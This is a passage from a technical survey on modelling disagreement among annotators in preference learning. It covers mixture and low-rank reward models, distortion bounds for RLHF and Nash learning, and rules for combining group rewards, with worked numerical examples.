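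The usual justification for BIC is also weaker for mixtures. It assumes that the likelihood has a single sharp peak and that the data determine each parameter to within an error of about 1/√n. Under these assumptions, the penalty for each parameter is half of log n on the log-likelihood scale, as in the formula. Suppose there is only one type and the developer fits two. The second component can have a share of zero and any reward function, or it can copy the first and take any share. All these settings predict the same choices, so the likelihood has a long flat ridge where BIC assumes a peak. The data don't determine the surplus parameters, and penalizing them in full makes BIC too reluctant to add components.

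For some families of mixtures, BIC still selects the right K given enough data. But it can only count groups that affect the choice rates. In anonymous comparisons, two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences produce the same choice rates as one indifferent person, so BIC will select K = 1 however large the dataset is.

### A prior over the number of components

A Dirichlet process lets the developer avoid fixing K in advance. It is a prior over the shares of an unlimited list of components. Statisticians often describe it as breaking a stick, where component 1 gets a random fraction of the stick, component 2 gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, γ) distribution, so its average is 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.5, the expected shares are 67%, 22%, 7% and so on. Most components get almost nothing unless the data support them. Choi and Kim brought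 this prior to inverse reinforcement learning in 2012 to avoid having to choose the number of reward functions.

The developer still has to choose γ. Under the prior, the expected number of components in use after m comparisons is about γ log(1 + m/γ). With 10,000 comparisons, that is 5.0 for γ = 0.5 but only 1.2 for γ = 0.1. With a million comparisons and γ = 0.5, it is 7.3. The expected number grows with the data even if the population has a fixed number of types, so small components in the result may be spurious.

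### Fitting any distribution at all

Nonparametric maximum likelihood drops K and searches for the mixing distribution G, of any shape, that makes the recorded choices most probable. In one respect, this is easier than fitting a few components. The predicted choice rates are averages over G and the logarithm is concave, so the likelihood has no false peaks when G can take any shape. False peaks appear only when the analyst restricts G to a few movable components, as in EM.

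Li, Zhang and Bing approximate G with a large number of particles, 64 in most of their simulations. Each particle is a set of reward weights with a share of the population. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Scatter the particles at random within a fixed distance r of zero, and find the best shares for those positions.
2. Hold the shares fixed and move every particle a small step in the direction that most improves the fit. Choices that the current mixture finds improbable pull harder: one with a predicted probability of 10% counts five times as much as one with 50%.
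3. After many steps, find the best shares again.
4. Repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

The size of a particle's step doesn't depend on its share, so a particle with no share can still move somewhere useful and gain one later. Finding the best shares is the slow part. Doing it after every 1,000 steps instead of after every step cut the running time from 71 minutes to 12 and changed the error by less than 1%.

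Li, Zhang and Bing prove that, for any dataset, the likelihood converges with high probability to the best value that any distribution within the radius can reach, given enough particles and small enough steps. EM has no such guarantee. Their theorem doesn't give a practical formula for the number of particles needed, but in simulations with three features, 64 particles predicted about as well as EM with the correct K.

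Reward models have far more than three features, and the theoretical guarantee is of little use with that many. Ignoring constants, the bound on the squared error in the predicted choice rates scales as (log n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. With 50 features and 18,000 comparisons, the bound is about 10^46, although the squared error of a probability can't exceed 1.

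### Three groups or a bell curve?

The best-fitting choice rates for the recorded pairs are unique, but more than one distribution may produce them. Li, Zhang and Bing also note that there is always a best-fitting distribution made up of at most n + 1 separate points, where n is the number of comparisons. An analyst can therefore find distinct types of people even when the true distribution is continuous.

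Here is an example with one feature, on which responses differ by at most one unit. People's weights on it follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so nobody belongs to a group. Compare them with a population of three types:

| Share | Weight on the feature |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | −0.73 |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 2.73 |

Even on the pairs where the two populations differ most, people choose the first response 69.7% of the time in the bell-curve population and 69.8% of the time in the population with three types. The gap is smaller on other pairs. Telling the populations apart would take well over a million anonymous comparisons. With far fewer, a developer could write profiles of the contrarians, the mainstream and the enthusiasts without knowing whether these groups exist.

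This question is much easier to answer with panel data. The median number of comparisons per person in Community Alignment is 67. If each person made that many comparisons, using the most different pairs, an analyst could estimate a typical person's weight to within about 0.3. Three real types would then appear as three peaks in a histogram of the weights. With hundreds of features, 67 comparisons are far too few to estimate each person's weights.

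### Several orderings inside one language model

Mixtures can also describe a single decision-maker whose choices are inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied a mixture to the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by who should die in a Moral Machine dilemma. Each task had 50 items, and each model judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

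The researchers first tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain the choices. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, a single ordering with independent noise requires it to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Violations were significantly larger than the single-ordering model predicted, even when the researchers held the instructions and the order of the options fixed. (The test relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.)

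They then fitted a mixture in which component k picks item i over item j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)

Here θ_ik is item i's score in component k, and α_k is the probability that the choice is a coin toss that doesn't depend on the scores. The shares π_k had a Dirichlet-process prior truncated at five components. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result with an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k), which is 2 for two equal components but about 1.4 for a 90/10 split.

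| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

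The asterisks mark fits that didn't converge properly. The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

A mixture can't be the whole explanation for the inconsistency. OLMo's choices about half-lives violated the single-ordering rule by one of the largest margins in the study, yet the fitted mixture had just one component. GPT-OSS's violations on the same task were much smaller, but its mixture had two. Something else, such as errors that depend on the particular pair, must explain OLMo's violations.

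Chawla and colleagues attributed 59% of people's Moral Machine comparisons to a component that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that reverses this and protects doctors and executives, and 15% to one with no clear relation to the first. These are shares of pooled comparisons, so they don't show that 26% of people hold the second view. If the second ordering were the exact reverse of the first, and neither involved coin tosses, the first ordering alone, with 61% of choices made by coin toss, would produce the same choice rates as the two together. The fitted orderings aren't exact opposites, but the closer they are to being opposites, the more the split between them depends on the prior.

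To check the method, the researchers generated data from the mixture and tried to recover the components. The correlation between true and estimated scores was 1.00 with one component. With five it was 0.95 in the example they show, and most of the error was in the smallest components. Recovery failed when many components had similar scores, and when most choices were random. They report good recovery for up to four components, but they tested only one, two, three and five. The two highest figures in the table, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the cap of five, so the true numbers could be higher. Recovery was also already getting worse at that point. They did not test data from a different process, such as tastes that vary continuously.

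Some components clearly aren't values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but in the mixture for DeepSeek-R1, two components with a combined share of 41% ranked it third among the 50 cities, and the largest component ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

### When everyone has their own weights

If people vary continuously, a developer can give each person their own reward function and keep the problem manageable by building all the functions from the same few parts:

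r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x)

Here x is a response together with its prompt, φ(x) is a list of B numbers that describe it, and w_u holds person u's weight on each number. φ is the same for everyone, so the developer can learn it from all the comparisons together, and only the B weights differ from person to person. In a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each response, every row is a weighted sum of the same B rows. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, and recommendation systems for films and products have long used the same idea.

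Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this to language models. They take the 4,096 numbers that a pretrained reward model computes for each response and learn a matrix that turns them into B basis rewards. Each person's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. Training minimises

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ −log σ(w_u · [φ(winner) − φ(loser)])

where n_u is the number of comparisons from person u and the inner sum runs over those comparisons. Dividing by n_u gives each person the same influence, however many comparisons they made. For a new person, LoRe keeps φ fixed and fits only the weights, which is a small problem with no false peaks. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a similar linear model in 2025 under the name of reward features.

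A mixture over types is the special case where every person puts all their weight on one basis reward. A person who spreads their weight over several basis rewards has a weighted sum of objectives, and the first section showed that a weighted sum predicts different choices than a mixture of people does.

The number of basis rewards can differ from the number of groups. The blunt, cautious and cheerful annotators form three groups, but two basis rewards, directness and cheerfulness, can describe them all if the cautious group can have a negative weight on directness. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it would need three basis rewards.

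### What the low-rank form identifies

If everyone's weights are multiplied by an invertible matrix and φ by its inverse, every reward stays the same. The choices can therefore determine the shared space of reward functions and people's relative positions in it, but not its axes. A developer who labels the first basis reward "brevity" is using one of infinitely many bases that fit the choices equally well.

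LoRe's restrictions on the weights remove some of this freedom. Suppose r_1 rewards brevity and r_2 rewards warmth, and consider two alternative basis rewards:

s_1 = 0.8 r_1 + 0.2 r_2

s_2 = 0.2 r_1 + 0.8 r_2

Weighting r_1 at 70% and r_2 at 30% gives the same rewards as weighting s_1 at 83% and s_2 at 17%. If everyone's weight on r_1 lies between 20% and 80%, both pairs fit everyone perfectly. But someone who cares only about brevity would need a negative weight on s_2, which LoRe forbids. So the basis rewards are meaningful only if some people put all their weight on one of them.

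Whether people form separate clusters in this space doesn't depend on the axes, so a developer could fit LoRe and look for them. With only a few comparisons per person, though, the estimated weights can form clusters even when people's true weights don't.

Imagine a thousand people who all put 60% of their weight on r_1 and 40% on r_2. Each judges three pairs in which r_1 favours A by one unit and r_2 favours B by one unit. Everyone's true reward gap is 0.2, so everyone picks A 55% of the time. These are the weights that LoRe's fitting rule would give them:

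| Times the person picked A | Estimated weight on r_1 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 17% |
| 2 | 85% | 41% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 9% |

No one's estimate is near the true 60%. The histogram shows two groups, although everyone has the same taste. This worry is realistic because Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training comparisons per person in PRISM.

### Prototypes and encoders

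In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also describe each person as a weighted average of K shared prototypes. One version gives each person an ideal point in a learned space and rewards responses close to it. The other is a low-rank model in which the prototypes depend on the prompt. For a simplified form of the first version with D features, they prove that each person needs to provide a number of comparisons roughly proportional to K instead of D. However, the proof requires data from at least on the order of D² people to learn the shared part of the model. For 1,000 features that means about a million annotators, though PAL worked with far fewer in practice.

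Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't fit weights for each person. It trains a neural network, called an encoder, to read a few of a person's comparisons and output a probability distribution over a hidden description z. A second network predicts rewards from the response and z. Training maximises

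E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's distribution for that person and p is a prior shared by everyone. The penalty keeps q close to the prior when a person's comparisons contain little information, which offers some protection against false camps like the ones above. The distribution also shows how uncertain the description is. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to pick the most informative questions, and reached the same performance with half as many.

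Both methods did well on disagreements that the researchers had constructed. Poddar and colleagues built a dataset with two kinds of user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest, and removed the pairs on which they agreed. VPL predicted 74.8% of choices. A single reward model predicted 49.8%, because it could do no better than about chance when the users always disagreed. With four kinds of user, VPL's accuracy fell to 61.5%, and the single model's was 53.5%. Chen and colleagues used a dataset of summaries in which the majority always preferred the longer one and the minority the shorter. After ten comparisons from each new person, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices. A personalised version of DPO that treats all new people alike predicted 55.3%.

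Bose and colleagues compared the methods on less artificial data. The table shows accuracy for new people, whose comparisons played no part in learning the shared components:

| | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from each new person | 9 | 50 | About 4 |
| Single reward model | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
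| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suit LoRe because their rewards are weighted sums of ten existing reward models. On the Reddit and PRISM data, which come from real people, VPL and PAL did slightly worse than a model that ignores who is choosing.

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large, because four choices between two responses can distinguish at most 16 kinds of person. On the Reddit summaries, where new people supplied 50 comparisons each, LoRe gained only 2.4 points, though that test had only 20 new people. Until someone repeats the PRISM result, the smaller gain seems a safer guide to what personal weights can add.

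The way developers collect data may be part of the trouble. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat earlier reward models with a single prototype, which means without modeling any differences between people. They point out that strict instructions make annotators apply the developer's criteria instead of their own. A dataset collected under such instructions would show little disagreement even if people's own preferences differed a great deal.

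### Someone unlike everyone else

Suppose a developer has learned two reward functions from earlier annotators. The weights on directness and cheerfulness are (3, 0.1) for the blunt group and (−3, 0.1) for the cautious group. A new user cares only about cheerfulness, with weights of (0, 3). If two answers differ by one unit of cheerfulness, this user picks the more cheerful one 95% of the time.

A mixture uses Bayes' rule to estimate which camp the user belongs to. Both camps would pick the cheerful answer only 52.5% of the time, so the mixture predicts 52.5% whatever the user chose earlier. More comparisons can't help, because neither camp matches the user's preferences. LoRe has the same problem. Its weights have to add up to 1, so any combination of the two reward functions has a cheerfulness weight of 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL also can't serve people who fall outside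 the range its prototypes span.

With unrestricted weights, the developer could multiply each of the two functions by 15 and add them. The directness weights would cancel, and the cheerfulness weights would add up to 3. But this would multiply any error in the learned functions by 15, and it wouldn't help a user who cared about something that neither function measured, such as whether answers cite their sources.

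VPL isn't limited to averages, since its encoder can output any z and its reward network can depend on z in complicated ways. But it learns what different values of z mean from the training population. If nobody in that population cared mainly about cheerfulness, VPL has had no examples to learn that reward function from.

The developer can do more for an unusual group whose members are already in the training data. A mixture can give them their own component if K is large enough and they have made enough choices to stand out. A low-rank model has to use one of its B dimensions for them. If they make up 2% of people, they contribute only about 2% of LoRe's training loss, so the fit may improve more if that dimension captures a finer distinction within the majority. Average accuracy would hardly show the difference, so a developer who worries about isolated minorities should look at the people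 the model predicts worst.

### Components that aren't values

All these methods assume that an annotator's choices reflect lasting preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found PRISM annotators contradicting their own earlier scores, and they argue that some choices don't reflect lasting preferences.

Random answers weaken the signal, and the models can fit them as if they were mixed preferences. Suppose LoRe's basis includes a reward function r and its exact opposite, −r. Someone who shares the goals behind r but chooses carelessly will make choices that fit r/2. LoRe can't scale down a person's rewards, so it will give this annotator a weight of 75% on r and 25% on −r, which looks like a thoughtful person with mixed feelings.

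Developers with panel data can test for lasting differences between people by splitting each person's comparisons in half, fitting the model to each half, and checking whether the same people are grouped together. If there are two equal types and each half classifies 80% of people correctly, the two classifications should agree for 68% of people, compared with 50% if the types were meaningless. If they agree no more often than chance, either the types aren't real or each person has made too few comparisons to detect them.

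A component can pass this test without representing a value. An annotator who always picks the longer response to get through the work faster will do so in both halves. So will someone who always picks the response on the left, unless the developer shuffles the order. The test also can't show that people fall into groups, because cutting a bell curve down the middle would produce two sets of people who differ consistently too.

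Annotators can also be consistently wrong about facts, as DeepSeek-R1's choices were about Denver. If some annotators reliably miss a certain kind of error in the responses, a mixture could give them a component that seems to reward that error. The developer can show these annotators the correct information and ask them to choose again. If they change their minds, the developer shouldn't train the chatbot to score well on that component.

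## Can the average be learned without separating the groups?

To maximise average utility, a developer training one chatbot for everyone needs only the average reward of each response, which can be easier to learn than the mixture of reward functions. In an earlier example, anonymous comparisons couldn't distinguish a population split 60/40 from one in which 80% of people were indifferent, but the average weights were the same in both.

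### Why aim for the average?

The best-known argument, which Aouad and colleagues summarise, comes from the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. Suppose each person ranks gambles consistently enough to have an expected utility, and society's ranking of gambles is just as consistent and treats everyone alike. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities.

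The proof mainly uses the fact that expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Under the last assumption, society's expected utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Since all of these are linear, society's must be a weighted sum of the individuals', plus a constant. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal.

Equal weights mean little unless people's utilities are on a common scale. Doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change their choices between gambles, but it doubles their influence on the sum. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a common scale, in which a reward gap of 1 gives everyone a 73% chance of picking the response with the higher reward. A careful annotator therefore counts as caring more than a careless one with the same goals. Aouad and colleagues also note that reward models deal with definite responses, while Harsanyi's theorem is about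 gambles.

Shirali and colleagues give another argument for using the average. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. Suppose one type gives A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. A rule that maximises the lowest reward picks B. If we add 5 to both of the second type's rewards, which changes none of its choices, the same rule picks A. The average favours A by 0.5 in both cases.

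They prove that, under weak conditions, the rule has to be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Strictly, any increasing function of a weighted sum also keeps the ranking. They treat equal weights as the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The argument would no longer be convincing if the developer had a common zero. For instance, everyone could compare each response with getting no answer, if the developer was willing to assume that getting no answer is worth the same to everyone.

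Unlike Borda count, the average doesn't depend on which responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from Pew surveys and found that a different mix of candidate answers could change the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count with equal sampling, although it was no group's first choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

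### How much can anonymous comparisons miss?

Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average in general, as the two-type example (51.2%) showed. Shirali and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of comparisons, no method can reliably beat random guessing. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100 and add 99 indifferent people for each original member, the average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the comparisons become coin tosses. With a large enough multiplier, the data look like pure noise whatever the true ranking is.

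A method that can't find the best response might still find a good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks A over B with probability σ(c[u(A) − u(B)]), where c measures how consistently people choose.

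If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

c / (4σ(c) − 2)

when there are many possible responses. To see why, let c = 10. Suppose 4.8% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and all others 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, so the data contain no clue about which response is special. But its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other response.

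| Consistency c | How often people follow the strongest possible preference | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The distortion of both RLHF and DPO is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can reach that limit, but they show that for large c its distortion is at least about c, or twice the unavoidable amount.

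Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. Instead of fitting a reward function, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy that stays close enough to the original chatbot. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(c(u − v)) − ½ ≤ c(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(c) − ½)/c

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives 0 ≤ W_Nash/4 − ℓW_best, where W is average utility. So W_best/W_Nash is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the minimum above.

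RLHF has no such protection when the trained chatbot must stay close to the original. Following a construction by Gölz and colleagues, suppose c = 10 and nearly everyone gives responses P, Q and R utilities of 0.1, 0 and 1. One person in 5,000 gives Q a utility of 1 and both P and R a utility of 0. P and Q almost always lose to R, but because of that one person in 5,000, Q beats R slightly more often than P does, about 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2. If nearly all the comparisons involve R, the fitted model ranks Q above P. Suppose also that the original chatbot almost never gives R, so the KL limit rules it out. RLHF then moves the chatbot to Q, which has an average utility of 0.0002, although P would have given 0.1.

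This example is contrived because R has to appear about 21,000 times as often as P or Q. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the chatbot that training starts from.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tests a more typical case, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities. It simulates one comparison per person, which always follows that person's ratings. The worst-case bound is infinite in this setting, but Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups. Its policy had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees at random, which limited how large the distortion could be.

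Serving the coffees completely at random did better than Nash learning for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.12. Nash learning had raised the population's average by lowering it for several groups. A method that was given everyone's group memberships, and could serve different coffees to different people, achieved a distortion of 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, given enough data, this method's worst-case bound for each listed group is the same as the one for the whole population.

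### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that people's rewards are symmetric around the average. For each person whose preference for A over B is some amount above average, another person's is the same amount below. Their sign estimator keeps the usual reward model but replaces the cross-entropy loss with a classification loss, which counts the comparisons the model ranks incorrectly.

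Let d be the average of r(A) − r(B) over the population, and let e be one person's deviation from it. A random person picks A with probability g(d), where

g(t) = E[σ(t + e)]

By symmetry, e and −e have the same distribution, so E[σ(e)] = E[σ(−e)]. They add up to 1 because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1, so each is ½ and g(0) = ½. Since g increases with t, more than half of people pick A exactly when d is positive. The average reward function therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, and no other reward function can make fewer mistakes.

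(The symmetry has to hold for differences between responses. The paper states it for each response separately, which isn't quite enough. Suppose three equal groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on response A and by 0, 1 and −1 on response B. Both sets are symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2.)

Symmetry holds if people's weights follow a bell curve, a common assumption in economics. It also holds for any two camps of equal size. When the camps' weights were (2, −1) and (0, 1), the standard fit gave some weight to a feature that should have had none. The sign estimator would correct this.

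The classification loss shows which response is better on average but not by how much, so a developer has to choose the strength of the KL penalty without a natural scale for the rewards. The loss is also hard to minimise, since a small change in the model usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training. They prove that, with linear rewards, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

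### A mild majority defeats it too

In the two-type example, 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10, so the average utility is −2.3. The option still gets 51.2% of the choices, so the sign estimator ranks it above doing nothing. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of example to criticize standard RLHF, but their own sign estimator gives the same wrong ranking. The deviations from the average, +3.3 for the majority and −7.7 for the minority, are far from symmetric.

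When symmetry fails, the sign estimator follows the majority. In the dinner example, it would recommend steak however strongly the vegetarians objected. A small group with a lot at stake, such as students who depend on a Pell Grant, skews the population, so the symmetry assumption is least safe when a developer has the most reason to care about how strongly people feel.

### The test on 200 simulated people

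In the simulated population described earlier, the standard fit pointed 63 degrees away from the true average. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the true average fell from about 12–13% of pairs to 8%. The population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation of it. When the researchers multiplied the variance of people's reward weights by 12, both methods got worse, but the sign estimator disagreed with the true average on 11.2% of pairs, compared with 18.2% for the standard fit.

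Aouad and colleagues also tried the hard-assignment EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF, which needs annotator identifiers. EM with two components improved on the single reward model, but the results got worse with three and five, and the sign estimator beat all of them. However, this test made it hard for EM to assign users to the right group, because each user supplied only five comparisons and two personas' chances of picking a given response differed by only 10 percentage points on average.

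The personas' preferences also came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, not from the real people behind the personas. In earlier work, language models predicted such people's answers to other survey questions about 88% of the time, but nobody asked the people themselves about these 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. Real people's disagreements may be more lopsided than the ones the model generated.

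### Response times

How long someone takes to choose may show how much they care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about A and B before deciding. The evidence drifts towards A at a rate v, which is A's utility minus B's, and the person chooses A if the evidence reaches b first or B if it reaches −b first.

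The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the times are ignored. The average time is (b/v) tanh(bv), which is shorter for stronger preferences. With b = ½, someone who gains 1 from an option takes 0.23 units of time on average, someone who loses 10 takes 0.05, and someone who loses 100 takes 0.005. The times would make it easy to tell apart the populations with M = 10 and M = 100, whose choices were almost identical.

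Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t. The weight, taken as positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B, is an unbiased estimate of that person's v. For quick decisions, w(t) is close to b/t − 1/b, where the method estimates b from the fastest responses. Averaging these signed weights over the dataset gives the average utility difference, even if each person made only one anonymous choice. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1 with unlimited data, so the developer can find the response with the highest average utility.

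In simulations, the error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the standard fit levelled off. A second test used 13,793 real choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. It compared both estimates with the average of weights fitted separately to each of 98 participants. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the standard fit pointed only 6 to 7 degrees away from this average, which left little room for improvement, and the response-time estimate pointed about 4 degrees away.

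Chatbot comparisons would be a harder test of the method. Annotators spend much of their time reading, and the method has to subtract that time to measure hesitation. It also assumes that everyone has the same b, or is equally cautious. Careless annotators are a particular problem because w(t) grows as t shrinks, so someone who rushes by always picking the longer response would appear to have a very strong preference for length. Preference datasets for language models don't usually record response times, but developers could easily record them and check for these problems.

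### Ratings against two fixed standards

Annotators could also rate each response separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from the version of distributional preference learning that models each response's utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every μ and every s leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

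Their solution is to label whether a response meets a low standard L and a high standard H. If z_L and z_H are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of labels above each standard, then

s = (H − L)/(z_L − z_H) and μ = L + s·z_L

Suppose L = −1 and H = 1, and a response meets the low standard 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Then z_L is 1 and z_H is 0, so s is 2 and μ is 1.

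If the labels came from the whole population and everyone used the same standards, μ would be the average utility. But this assumes that utilities follow a normal curve. In the two-type example, 70% of people would put the option above any standard between −10 and 1. With both standards in that range, z_L equals z_H, so the formulas have no finite solution. A label of "below the low standard" is also the same whether someone loses 10 or 100.

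Fang and colleagues took their labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the experiments don't test whether human ratings would reveal a population's average. Training on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 71.7% to 80.4%, but lowered it on a second benchmark, PPE-P, from 59.3% to 58.2%. The gain on RewardBench may come more from the judge's ability to recognize good answers than from a better account of disagreement.

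### What annotator identifiers add

Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is already useful. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate V, the variance of people's reward differences, and add a correction to DPO:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V

Here d is again the average reward difference, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO leaves out the second term. In a simulation with three types, whose favourite responses lay at −10, 0 and 10, the responses near −10 and 10 had the highest average reward. Standard DPO preferred responses near 0, while the corrected version preferred those near −10 and 10. But the formula is an approximation that is accurate only when people don't differ too much. In the two-type example with M = 10, it predicts that 95% of choices go to the option, whereas the true share is 51%.

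With more information, the developer can learn the average exactly. Suppose there are K types of equal size, and one person of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the unanimous verdicts. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are

Π_k σ(d_k)/σ(−d_k) = e^(d_1 + … + d_K)

where d_k is type k's reward difference. These are the odds in a Bradley–Terry model whose reward gap is K times the average, so DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the gap multiplied by K, learns the average reward.

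Using unanimous verdicts works even for skewed populations. Suppose three types prefer A by 1 and a fourth prefers B by 5. The average favours B by 0.5, but A gets 55% of the individual choices. Of the unanimous verdicts, 88% favour B. However, only 2.2% of the pairs produce a unanimous verdict.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, which here means the other 97.8%. The proof covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the prompt and responses only through the new and original policies' probabilities.

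The unanimous-verdict loss was tested on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. It raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the dataset was built by resampling the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so a developer using real annotators would have to pay for the discarded judgements too.

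To waste less data, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging their rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the result, and then running DPO. This also uses the disagreements, but the developer has to separate the groups first.

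## How should separated rewards be combined into one policy?

After separating the groups, a developer has a reward function and a population share for each, but still has to decide what a single chatbot should do when the groups want different things. Collecting more preference comparisons can't settle this, because every rule for combining rewards implies a view about whose gains matter and how much. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, calls the choice of rule itself a value judgement.

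### Four rules and three responses

Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of a chatbot's users and group 2 makes up 40%. The table shows how much each group would gain from each of three new responses, compared with the original chatbot's answer.

| Response | Gain, group 1 | Gain, group 2 | Weighted sum | Smallest gain | Largest regret | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | 8.8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
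| B | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 | 9 | 30 |

The weighted sum multiplies each group's gain by its share, adds the results, and selects the response with the highest total, which is A. Max-min selects the response whose smallest gain is largest, which is C. A group's regret is the gain it would get from its favourite response minus the gain it actually gets, so group 2's regret under A is 6 − 1 = 5. Min-max regret selects the response whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. Nash welfare selects the response with the largest product of gains, which is also B.

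Moving from B to C shows how the rules differ. It lowers group 1's gain by five units and raises group 2's by two. The weighted sum picks B because group 1 is larger and loses more than group 2 gains. Max-min picks C because the smallest gain rises from 4 to 5, and would still pick C if group 1 made up 99% of users. Min-max regret picks B because C would leave group 1 nine units short of what its favourite option gives it. Nash welfare compares proportional changes, and picks B because moving to C would halve group 1's gain but raise group 2's by only half.

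(The table assumes that the chatbot always gives the same response. A chatbot that gave B one time in seven and C otherwise would raise the smallest expected gain to 5.7.)

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. It scores a response by

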